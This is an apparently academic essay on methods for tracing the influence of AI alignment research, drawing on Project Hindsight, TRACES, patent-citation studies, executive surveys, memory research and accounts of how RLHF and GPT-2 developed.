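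People sometimes take up an idea without its name. The biologist Günter Blobel introduced the term "protein topogenesis" in 1980 for the way proteins find their places in and across the cell's membranes. A search of Scopus, a large database of papers, returns only 51 results for the term. Jinson, Maienschein and Laubichler (2026), in *A computational case study of Günter Blobel's idea of protein topogenesis*, looked instead for words from Blobel's definition, such as "outer" and "bound", near the word "membrane". In 1984–86 these combinations were common in papers citing Blobel and much rarer in a sample of the wider field. By 1988–90 the wider field used them about as often as Blobel's citers had, although none of the sampled papers cited his 1980 paper.

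Jinson and colleagues call this a clear fingerprint of Blobel's influence, which seems too strong. Each sample of the wider field contained 19 papers, and the authors chose the word combinations because Blobel's early citers used them most, so the other samples were likely to start lower. A new laboratory technique that drew everyone towards membranes would produce the same delay. The study does show why searching only for an agenda's own term can miss its influence. A search for "dissent lines" would miss a lab that adopted the university group's checker but called it "second-pass review".

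A term can also become so broad that its shared use is only weak evidence of influence. Ngo argues that AI companies have "watered down" the term "alignment" "to meaninglessness". His main example is Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, which presented training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as alignment research. In his view, Anthropic was inventing the assistant in order to have something to align. He adds that "harmless" soon came to include avoiding offensive or politically awkward answers, which is far from keeping control of a very powerful system. He still considers the alignment problem real and important, but has given up on "alignment research" as a name for work worth promoting.

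Researchers at the labs have defended the broader use of the term. The Anthropic paper argued that earlier alignment work had been narrow or speculative because capable general models did not yet exist, and that once they did, researchers should work on the problem directly. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, which covers a chat assistant as much as a superintelligence. OpenAI researchers described their 2022 work on training models to follow instructions as a step towards methods for more capable systems, and argued that working on current models shows which methods succeed. On this view, aligning current and future models is one continuous problem whose early stages happen to be commercially useful.

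The disagreement is about whether techniques that make today's assistants obedient will still work on systems that people can no longer check. The labs have the stronger argument about definitions, since Christiano's was published four years before ChatGPT. But Ngo is right that using the word "alignment" no longer proves that an earlier agenda influenced a team. A company's "alignment team" may be researchers studying deception or engineers making a chatbot more polite, and either group would use the word with or without that influence.

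One way around the problem is to classify work by its content instead of its vocabulary. *Whose Safety?* (Silva with Serena Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences according to written definitions, and found that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. This was a rise from roughly 35 papers a year to about 1,300, so a newcomer could now have picked up the field's vocabulary almost anywhere. Silva describes the definitions as the study's main design decision, and a historian of alignment must also define the field before asking what it caused. Alignment research clearly shaped ChatGPT if it includes teaching models to follow instructions, but the same documents show much less influence if that work counts as product development under a borrowed name.

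## Tracing patents and products back to research

A historian who follows references or shared terms starts with a research agenda and looks for its effects. A historian can also start with a finished product and trace each part back to its source. This guards against some wishful thinking, because the product exists and its makers must have got their ideas somewhere. But studying only successful products leaves out research that led nowhere, so the method can show what a product drew on but not how often research of that kind leads to a product.

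### Twenty weapons and five inventions

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn whether its research spending had improved its weapons. The final report is *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a sea mine and a transport aircraft. They compared each one with older equipment that did roughly the same job, and listed the science and technology that was new. They then asked the people who had used each new item where they got it, and asked whoever those people named the same question, until they reached the originator.

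The teams counted "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it. They considered only work done after the Second World War and had about three months for each system. They documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, published the main results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two events, came from undirected science, research meant to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

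The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the undirected science in American universities, had reason to dislike this result. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in 1966 that the NSF and another government science office had expressed concern about a draft that described the contribution of recent undirected research as "very small". The released version instead stated that recent science contributed most when it was "oriented".

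The NSF then commissioned its own study, the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. Its researchers charted the events that led to magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in frozen gas. The chart for ferrites, which early computers used for memory, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial computer memories in the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of the events were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without regard to its application. The institute concluded that all five innovations had originated in such research.

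| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | 20 weapons and military systems, compared with their predecessors | Five new civilian technologies |
| Earliest events counted | 1945 | 1850s |
| Where the trace stops | After the system's development | When the innovation first appears |
| Who labels the events | Teams using one detailed scheme | Each technology's team, with more discretion |
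| Share credited to research without a practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

Critics mostly attributed the gap between Hindsight and TRACES to the time window, and the TRACES data allow a rough check of its effect. In TRACES, 70 per cent of the non-mission events and 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones happened more than 20 years before the innovations appeared. Excluding events that old would cut the non-mission events from 70 in every 100 to 21. If the other 30 were all about as recent as the mission-oriented ones, about 19 of them would remain. The non-mission share would then fall from 70 to about 53 per cent, which is a large drop but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

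The choice of starting point probably explains more of the difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight's teams listed only what was new since the previous weapon, so they left out everything that both weapons relied on, such as Maxwell's equations. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers about this, noting that someone who didn't know wave mechanics was unlikely to have invented the transistor. The teams also gave every event equal weight, so a basic advance in electronics counted for no more than a better fuse. TRACES, by contrast, stopped at a point where Hindsight was still finding a lot of engineering. About 41 per cent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 per cent of those behind Minuteman II, occurred after development of the weapon had begun. The studies also classified events differently, so a new material, which Hindsight classed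 as technology, could count as non-mission research in TRACES.

The same choices would decide how much credit alignment research received in a trace of an AI product. A team that compared a lab's 2026 model with its 2025 model would leave out RLHF, because both models used it. A team working like the TRACES researchers might go back to 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model of paired comparisons that many RLHF systems use, and alignment research would appear late in a long list of contributions.

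Hindsight's findings about the order of events are more useful for process tracing. More than 85 per cent of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. The cost explanation predicts the same order in the lab example, where managers would first want a cheaper way to review answers and engineers would then find the checker. A historian should therefore find out when the lab first described the problem, as well as when the agenda's researchers first published a solution. A later study of four Army systems looked for the factors that had helped each system through development instead of trying to assign credit. Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) drew on that study for policy advice in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*.

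### Ten medical advances

In 1976 the medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced ten major clinical advances in treating heart and lung disease back to the articles that had made them possible. According to the review *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, they identified about 2,500 publications, then selected and classified a smaller set of key articles. They reported that 41 per cent of the articles essential for later advances had no clinical aim at the time, and that 62 per cent of the key articles came from basic research.

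Funders cited these figures for decades. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat the exercise in *From Bedside to Bench* and concluded that the method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* reports that one problem was that it was unclear whose opinions the original study relied on. Comroe and Dripps also defined basic research broadly, counting any study that tried to find the mechanism behind an observation, so research on patients could qualify.

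Grant and colleagues also worked back through the references behind advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and classed only between 2 and 21 per cent of the underlying research as basic. The field and the method both differed from those behind the 62 per cent figure for heart and lung disease, so this result doesn't show that the earlier figure was too high. Grant's team used a program that sorted papers by the journal that published them, on a scale from clinical observation to basic research, so a study of cells in a clinical journal would count as clinical. The advocacy group Speaking of Research, which defends animal experiments, quotes a later email from Grant in *In defense of "The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science"* (2010). By then he believed that this way of sorting papers was "too crude".

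There is no agreed figure for medicine, mostly because of disagreement about what to count. Long chains of earlier work are easier to establish. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* reports a more recent study that traced the cancer drug ipilimumab to 433 publications over 46 years and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor to 355 over 47 years. But when a drug draws on hundreds of papers, the fact that a particular paper is among them is weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

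Anyone who traces an AI technique back to "alignment research" will face the same problem of deciding which papers the label covers. A simple precaution is to have two people who disagree about the field's importance classify the same papers separately, and to publish how often they agree. This would have exposed the weakness in Comroe and Dripps's study much sooner.

### Patents that cite papers

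Hindsight took about 40 person-years to cover 20 systems. Patents allow a similar search over millions of inventions, because each patent lists earlier patents and papers. The list serves a legal purpose by recording "prior art", the earlier work that limits what a new patent can claim. In the United States, applicants must disclose the relevant prior art they know about, and a patent examiner adds whatever else seems relevant.

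In 2022 Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi released a dataset linking patents to scientific papers, including nearly 16 million references from the full text of American and European patents. Their program found 87.6 per cent of the references in a hand-checked sample, with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Earlier researchers had mostly used the official list of references on a patent's front page. Marx and Fuegi found that references in the body of a patent were less likely than those on the front page to be reused from one patent to the next, and that ignoring them understates the connection between academic science and commercial invention.

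In a 2017 study of 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones counted the citation links between patents and research. A patent that cites a paper is at distance 1. A patent that cites no papers, but cites a patent that does, is at distance 2, and so on. They measured papers the same way, counting the links from each paper to the nearest patent. In the invented example, suppose the lab's patent on its checker cites the university group's March 2016 paper, and a call-centre company later patents a complaint-sorting system that cites only the lab's patent. The lab's patent is at distance 1 and the call-centre patent at distance 2.

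Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61 per cent of patents link back to a paper, and that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation link forward to a patent. The linked papers and patents are typically two to four citation steps from the other side. These links are good evidence that science and invention are connected in general, but weak evidence about any single paper. If about 80 per cent of cited papers would have a link whether or not they influenced an invention, finding one multiplies the odds that a paper did so by at most about 1/0.8, or 1.25. In a field where companies patent heavily, the absence of any link would be more informative, so the measure works better as a hoop test than as a smoking gun.

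Patent citations may not record influence, because an inventor may never have seen a patent that the examiner cited. After American patent records began to show which citations examiners had added, Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman (2006) found that examiners had added about two-thirds of the citations to earlier patents on the average patent, and all of them on 40 per cent of patents.

Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Michael Fogarty (2000) surveyed inventors about patents that their own patents had cited, and included a similar uncited patent as a placebo. Inventors reported more communication and learning in connection with the cited patents than with the placebos, but they could recall no influence for around half of the citations. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that citations are a usable but noisy measure of the flow of knowledge, for example between regions. For a historian, a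 single citation has no better than an even chance of reflecting influence, and a chain of several citations is even weaker evidence.

References to papers seem to be better evidence that a patent drew on public research than references to other patents, partly because patent examiners add far fewer references to papers. In 2013 Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen compared patents with a survey of company research labs and found that the labs' accounts of using public research matched their references to papers more closely than their references to patents. Neither kind of reference captured knowledge that came through contracts and private contact, which is one reason other researchers ask managers directly how many of their products needed academic research.

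### The Impact Project in software engineering

The nearest precedent in computing is the Impact Project, which the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery began in the early 2000s. Its organisers, who included Leon Osterweil and Alexander Wolf, wanted to know whether academic research had affected the way people build software. Each team took a technology already in wide use and worked back through publications, theses, earlier products and the memories of people involved. The technologies included systems for tracking changes to code, formal inspections of code, and middleware, which lets programs on different computers work together.

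Wolfgang Emmerich, Mikio Aoyama and Joe Sventek (2008) traced five kinds of middleware and concluded that without work at seven universities and six industrial labs, middleware would not exist "in its current form". Taken literally, this is a claim about middleware's form, and the evidence suits it, because a trace can connect a design feature in a product to the thesis that introduced it. The trace can't show that companies would have lacked middleware altogether, since banks and airlines needed their computers to exchange data regardless of the research.

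The project's organisers found that research typically took 10 to 20 years to reach widespread practice. It got there when researchers moved to companies or founded them, when others developed their prototypes further, and when committees wrote ideas into standards. Engineers rarely read a paper and implemented it. The investigators were mostly software engineering researchers writing about the value of their own field, and they started from successes, so there is reason to discount their verdict on how much research matters. Their account of the routes is more trustworthy, because they concede that papers alone did relatively little.

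Ideas in AI can move much faster. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences than the usual form of RLHF. Meta released its Llama 3 models 11 months later, in April 2024, and listed the method among those it had used to train them. This short lag makes the history easier to trace, since the participants are still around and their files are recent. It also suggests that a lab that missed the paper might have found a substitute within months.

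### What replaces patents in AI

The Llama 3 example relies on a company's own account of how it trained its model. AI companies patent some methods, but for most techniques a historian has to use references in technical reports and system cards, open-source training libraries, and released code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

A technical report can give the strongest evidence, because a company may state outright which methods it used. But reports vary widely in what they include. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed that it had used RLHF but withheld details of the model's architecture, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety.

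Open-source libraries leave a more continuous record. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, began as a reimplementation of work from a 2019 OpenAI paper on tuning language models to human preferences, and its early documentation credited that paper. A library's version history records the date and author of every change, so a historian can see when a method was added, who proposed it, and which paper the code cites. The library doesn't show which companies run it privately, and download counts include automated systems that fetch the same file many times a day.

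TRL also writes part of the documentation for models trained with it, including the name of the training method and a reference to the paper that introduced it. This resembles the citations an examiner adds to a patent. The reference is probably accurate about the method, but the person who trained the model may never have heard of the paper. The reference is therefore good evidence that the technique spread, but very poor evidence that the ideas behind it did.

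In a 2025 study, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees connecting each adapted model to the one it came from. Models in the same family resembled one another, but two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its offspring. Documentation grew shorter down the generations and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. The trees show which model an engineer started from, but not why the engineer chose it or which research shaped the first model in the family.

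Released weights show a model's architecture, and a historian who has the weights from before and after a round of training can measure what changed. The weights seldom show which training method caused the change, because several methods can produce similar behaviour. Training code shows the method more directly, but a company may release only the code that runs the model.

### What a company's silence hides

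In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to some of the questions and the addition of companies. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people use their models.

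Uneven disclosure can distort a historian's conclusions even if every published statement is true. Suppose a lab has taken ten outside ideas for testing its models and ten for training them. It describes its tests in system cards because customers and governments want to see them, but treats training as a trade secret. If nine of the testing ideas and two of the training ideas become public, a historian will conclude that outside research contributed more than four times as much to testing as to training, when the contributions were equal. Alignment agendas that produce tests will therefore tend to look more influential than those that produce training methods.

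When a lab doesn't disclose its work, outsiders also can't see the ideas it tried and abandoned. Tracing backward from a product would miss these ideas anyway, but they matter to a funder because a lab that spent three months on a research agenda's method before dropping it might have learned something from the failure.

Pilot studies for the Department of Defense's Project Hindsight suggested that firms would guard proprietary information from outside contractors tracing their work, and would respond better to a government agency. The department therefore used mostly its own staff, and hundreds of people searched old files and their memories to help them. Historians who trace a technique inside an AI company usually lack a government agency's authority, so they depend on what current and former employees are willing to tell them about the steps the company has not published.

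## Interviews, surveys and oral histories

Employees who are willing to talk may still be wrong about what influenced them. Interviewers also tend to mix questions about memory, such as "Had you read the 2016 paper before the February trial?", with counterfactual questions, such as "Would the lab have built the checker without it?" Having been present helps an engineer only a little in answering the second kind.

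### Asking firms what they could not have made

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked companies about the counterfactual directly. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), he drew a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries and asked their top research executives what share of the new products and processes the firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985 "could not have been developed (without substantial delay)" in the absence of recent academic research. He counted research as recent if it came within 15 years of the launch, and a delay as substantial if it was a year or more.

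| Industry (firms in the sample) | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs (6) | 27% | 29% |
| Instruments (7) | 16% | 2% |
| Metals (6) | 13% | 12% |
| Information processing (25) | 11% | 11% |
| Electrical equipment (14) | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals (15) | 4% | 2% |
| Oil (3) | 1% | 1% |
| Average of the industries | 11% | 9% |

A further 8 per cent of products and 6 per cent of processes had "very substantial aid" from academic research, meaning that the firms could have developed them without it, but only with much more money and time.

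The wording covers both innovations that required academic research and those that it only sped up, so Mansfield also asked how long the delay would have been without it. The firms believed that the products and processes in the table would have taken at least nine years longer on average. If the other products would have arrived on time anyway, academic research brought the average new product forward by about one year (0.11 × 9).

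Nobody could check Mansfield's figure of a nine-year delay. He admits that industrial or government researchers might have supplied the missing findings, though the firms thought this extremely unlikely. The survey also had no equivalent of the placebo patents that Jaffe and colleagues showed to inventors, so it cannot show how much credit executives would have given to research unrelated to their products. Mansfield's calculation also assumes that all academic research ends and that nobody is allowed to do similar work elsewhere, which he calls a "polar extreme". A funder can therefore learn almost nothing from the nine-year figure about the effect of losing one research group.

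Mansfield argues that the delay was long because firms often had little reason to do the academics' work themselves, since it seemed to have no direct use or they could not capture its benefits. This explanation applies poorly to AI techniques that make a product more pleasant to use, because a lab profits from finding them.

In a sequel with the same title, Mansfield (1998) surveyed 77 major firms about the years 1986 to 1994. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the share of innovations that depended on recent academic research had grown and exceeded 10 per cent. Executives evidently give similar answers when asked the same question again, which makes the survey repeatable, but they could be making the same mistake each time.

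*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) uses a 1994 survey that asked managers of American manufacturing research laboratories about things they were better placed to know. Of the 1,267 managers in the analysis, about 32 per cent reported that research at universities and government laboratories had suggested new projects, and about 36 per cent that it had helped to complete existing ones. A historian who looks only for the origin of a lab's projects would therefore miss the help with existing ones, which managers reported slightly more often.

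The managers also rated the channels through which this research reached them. About 41 per cent rated publications and reports at least moderately important to a recent major project, and roughly a third said the same of informal exchange, conferences and consulting. They rated patents and licences much lower. Informal exchange and consulting leave few public traces, which is the best reason to interview people. But the managers named customers as a source of new projects far more often than public research, so an interviewer who asks only about research will get a one-sided account.

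### How sincere witnesses go wrong

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know why they did something and offer a plausible reason instead. One of their examples, a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, resembles the case of an engineer asked where a new idea came from. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution, which was difficult to find, was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. People who had also received a useless hint credited that hint instead.

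Researchers asked what influenced them may leave out a paper that helped and credit one that only sounds as if it should have. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that verbal reports are much more reliable when people describe what they were attending to, during the work or soon after it, than when they explain its causes. This seems right, so "What did you have open on your desk that week?" is a better interview question than "What inspired you?"

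People also mistake other people's ideas for their own. In a 1989 study, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. When participants later tried to recall their own answers or think of new ones, several per cent of their answers had come from someone else in the group. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) found that people were more likely to claim someone else's idea if they had spent time improving it. An engineer who has spent a year adapting the university group's checker may similarly, and sincerely, remember inventing it.

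Hindsight changes what people remember having expected. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, participants tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A researcher asked in 2026 whether a technique looked inevitable in 2017 will likewise answer partly from knowledge of what happened since.

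Witnesses' accounts also change over time, often without the witnesses becoming less sure of them. The morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had students write down how they had heard the news. When 44 of them answered again about two and a half years later, a quarter were wrong on every major point, and many of those felt sure they were right. William Hirst and colleagues followed people's memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001 for ten years and found that most of the change came in the first year. After that, people mostly repeated the same version, including its errors. A founder who has told the same story at twenty conferences may therefore be remembering the talk rather than the events, and the retellings are not independent evidence.

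### Dates, rivals and people who lost the argument

The oldest way to check an interviewee's memory is against dated documents. In a 1962 interview with historians, Niels Bohr recalled that his theory of the hydrogen atom fell into place after a colleague, H. M. Hansen, asked him how it dealt with the lines in the spectrum and he looked up a formula for them. John Heilbron and Thomas Kuhn (1969) could test this against Bohr's letters to Ernest Rutherford. On 31 January 1913 Bohr wrote that he was not dealing with the visible spectrum at all, and on 6 March he sent a manuscript that explained it. The letters don't mention the conversation with Hansen, but something like it must have happened in the five weeks between them.

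Documents can also show which parts of a memory to trust. John Dean, Nixon's lawyer, testified in 1973 about meetings that the president turned out to have taped. Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes and found that Dean was right that there had been a cover-up but badly wrong about particular conversations, in which he had exaggerated his own role. Dates are especially easy to misremember. Alessandro Portelli, an oral historian, found that many steelworkers in the Italian town of Terni placed the death of their colleague Luigi Trastulli in the 1953 protests against mass lay-offs, but police had killed him in 1949 at a protest against Italy joining NATO. Portelli was interested in what the mistake meant to the workers, but it is also a warning for anyone tracing causes, because a four-year error can easily put a cause after its effect.

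Choosing witnesses matters as much as questioning them. Mansfield needed a random sample because he wanted to estimate a percentage. Oisín Tansey (2007) argued that a process tracer should instead seek out the people closest to the decision, starting with those whose jobs must have involved them and asking each for further names. People may recommend their friends, so it helps to start with witnesses from several sides, including someone who argued against the technique and lost.

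Rivals are also worth interviewing because they know how close the alternative came to happening. Only the translation group could tell a historian about its shelved project, and only the lab's engineers know which other checkers they tried. Mansfield (1995), in *Academic Research Underlying Industrial Innovations*, took a step in this direction by collecting data from more than 200 academic researchers as well as 66 firms. If an agenda's founder remembers a long correspondence with a lab but nobody at the lab remembers the founder, the historian knows that the accounts conflict but not yet whose memory is wrong.

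### What the makers of AI systems have told reporters

In March 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, *MIT Technology Review* published interviews with four people at OpenAI who had worked on it: John Schulman, Jan Leike, Liam Fedus and Sandhini Agarwal. They said its success had surprised them. Leike pointed out that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. His remark is good testimony by the standards above because it came early, made the company's achievement look somewhat smaller, and can be checked against release dates.

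Schulman gave Patel another account in May 2024, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2024). He began with the instruction-following models OpenAI already had. Comparing the two interviews would show whether his account had changed.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. The earliest interviews may be the most valuable to a historian. Hao spoke to Dario Amodei in 2019, and *What just happened?* quotes his explanation that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He gave that reason before GPT-3 existed and before anyone was arguing about who had started a race, so it can't be a product of hindsight, though it may still have been a justification for something he wanted to do anyway.

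Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In it, Hassabis recalls doubting that human feedback would turn DeepMind's language model into a usable chatbot, because the method "seemed too easy", and then seeing it work. This admission is useful evidence because people rarely invent stories in which they misjudged their own staff's project.

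### Did Paul Christiano favour scaling up GPT-2?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version was more than ten times the size of its predecessor. Mallaby writes of "the aggressive scaling favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano" and calls it the starting gun of a destabilising race. Christiano, then working on human feedback at OpenAI, told Richard Ngo that he did not support it. In the body of *What just happened?*, Ngo goes further, writing that, as he understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy internally while Geoffrey Irving supported it.

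Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and therefore has no independent memory of the dispute. He criticises Christiano at length in the same essay, so he is unlikely to have softened the story as a favour. Christiano may still misremember, because by 2026 many people concerned about AI safety regarded the scaling of language models as a mistake, and anyone would prefer to remember having opposed it.

Suppose Christiano would be 90 per cent likely to deny supporting the scaling if he never did, and 40 per cent likely if he did. His denial then multiplies the odds that he never supported it by 2.25. Suppose also that Mallaby would be 60 per cent likely to list him as a supporter if he was one, and 30 per cent likely if he was not, since a writer could easily group three colleagues who worked on safety together. The listing then halves those odds. These numbers are guesses, but with any similar ones the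 two statements nearly cancel.

The accounts may not contradict each other. Building GPT-2, publishing it and making the next model far larger were separate decisions. In September 2019 Christiano, Irving and others published experiments on training a version of GPT-2 from human preferences, and a colleague might remember people who used the model as having pushed for it. Christiano could also have disliked the plan but said little about it.

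Some documents would do much better than more interviews:

- Amodei's unreleased essay of around 2018 on computing power, with any comments that colleagues left in the margin. An online document normally keeps their names and dates.
- Requests for computing time from 2018 and early 2019, which would show who asked for the larger training runs.
- Messages and meeting notes from the safety team in the same months. A dated objection from Christiano would nearly settle the question in his favour, and a dated request for a bigger model would nearly settle it against him.
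- Mallaby's notes, which would show whether his source attended the discussions and whether he put the claim to Christiano.

Most of this is in OpenAI's files, though lawsuits can make such files public, as Elon Musk's did with some of the company's early emails. The public author list is a poor substitute. The GPT-2 paper lists Amodei and not Christiano, but it also omits Irving, whom both accounts describe as a supporter.

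Ngo himself withdrew a claim based on an inference of this kind. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that, according to one well-placed source, Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had made the claim because Amodei led the work and was its senior author.

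### What witnesses are not free to say

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year, had refused to sign. OpenAI apologised, said that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the agreements. Interviews that former staff gave before then contain less criticism than they would have offered freely, so some of them are worth interviewing again.

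Ordinary confidentiality conceals training details whether or not they support an outside agenda, so it leaves gaps in accounts more than it slants them, unlike a ban on criticism. Habits learned in press training can also outlast employment. A commenter on *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company steered researchers to answer questions about existential risk by dismissing it as science-fiction alarmism, and that relaxing this took months of internal argument. The commenter declined to discuss the company's relations with other labs, explaining that the old instincts "run too deep even now".

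People who own shares in a company or feel loyal to it have an interest in its version of events. Schulman, Leike and Fedus have all left OpenAI since they spoke to *MIT Technology Review*, which may have weakened their loyalty to OpenAI and created new loyalties elsewhere. Interests also differ between witnesses. A shareholder may prefer a story in which the company's own engineers did everything, while one safety researcher may want credit for a popular product and another may want no part of it. It is best to ask what each witness stands to gain from their answer.

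### An interview protocol

Before the first interview, the historian should write down which answers would count against the agenda. The questions below are for engineers and managers at the lab. The first comes before any mention of the agenda, because naming it gives interviewees the kind of hint that people in Maier's experiment readily credited.

| Question | An answer that counts against the agenda |
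|---|---|
| How did the lab come to use this technique, starting from the first time anyone raised the problem? | The story begins with a complaint, a bill or a competitor, and never reaches the agenda |
| When did you first hear of the idea, and what were you working on that month? | The lab had a design of its own by then |
| What else did you try, and how far did each attempt get? | An alternative was working, or was weeks from working |
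| If the agenda's main paper had not existed, who would have done what next? | The witness names a person, a method and a short delay |
| Which of the agenda's other proposals did you read and reject? | The lab took only what suited plans it already had |
| How much did this other paper help? (The historian picks a similar paper that the lab never used.) | The witness gives it as much credit as the agenda's paper |
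| Who would dispute your account, and what would they show me? | Someone has dated documents that tell another story |
| Do you hold shares in the lab, or have you signed anything that limits your answers? | None, but the reply affects the weight of all the others |

The historian should ask for documents only after the witness has answered, so that any discrepancies between the two can show up. The historian should also ask the agenda's founders which of the techniques credited to them would have appeared within a year anyway. A founder who can't name any is probably a poor judge of what would have happened without them.

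## Histories written by participants

Many of the people a historian would interview about alignment have already written its history, in the opening pages of surveys, in retrospective essays and in the comments on them. Participants know things that outsiders can't easily find out, and most of what they post has a date on it. But people who write the history of their own field tend to make a set of mistakes that a historian described in 1931.

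### Choosing ancestors

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised fellow historians who told English history as a story of progress in which Protestants and Whigs, the party that had stood up to the Crown, secured present-day liberties. One of his main examples was Martin Luther, whom such historians honoured as a founder of religious liberty. Neither Luther nor his Catholic opponents wanted this, but Butterfield argued that toleration came out of the long struggle between the two sides.

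Whig history means choosing forerunners because they resemble something that exists now, leaving out lines of work that failed, and writing as if the outcome had been the goal all along. A Whig history of the checker in the invented timeline might begin with a 1950s paper on proofreading machines that nobody in either group had read. It would leave out the translation group, which shelved its project, and describe the university group as working since 2014 towards the feature that the lab switched on in 2019.

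Historians can't do without present knowledge, as the philosopher David Hull argued in 1979. Someone who knows modern chemistry can work out which gas an eighteenth-century chemist had in his flask, and therefore why his results puzzled him. People also choose which questions to ask based on present interests, so few would care where RLHF came from if ChatGPT had flopped. But it is a mistake to choose which evidence to count based on the outcome.

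In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a stricter rule, symmetry, under which the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Historians of technology have since applied it to successes and failures. Around 2018, alignment researchers had three proposals for supervising systems that people could not check unaided: debate, recursive reward modelling and Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, which combines many imitations of a human into a more capable system. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that researchers discussed amplification by far the most. Amplification has since nearly disappeared, and RLHF is now widely used.

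Under the symmetry rule, a historian asks the same questions about RLHF and amplification, such as whether an engineer could build it with the models of the time and whether it improved a product straight away. RLHF did well on both counts and amplification did badly, so the same causes explain much of what happened to each, and the historian doesn't have to say that one spread because it worked and the other faded because its supporters moved on. Amplification's decline alone doesn't show that it was a bad idea, though it may have been. Ngo thinks that it hid the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the imitations.

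### Three family trees

The usual history of alignment starts with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in *Science* in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. It continues through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and other current methods. But Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick (2023) traced RLHF to economists' theories of preference and to control theory, and Timo Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) placed it in a line of mainstream machine learning research on learning from comparisons, with many applications in robotics. For each account, a historian can check whether the later researchers had read the earlier work.

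The link between Wiener and present methods is weak. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues quoted his warning at the start of a 2016 paper on cooperation between people and machines. But their method built on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. Russell had proposed it in 1998 while thinking about how animals and people learn, and control theorists had posed a similar problem in the 1960s. The quotation shows that Russell's group recognised Wiener as a forerunner, but not that he gave them the idea. The genealogy also usually omits the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, and who published a rebuttal in *Science* the same year as Wiener's warning.

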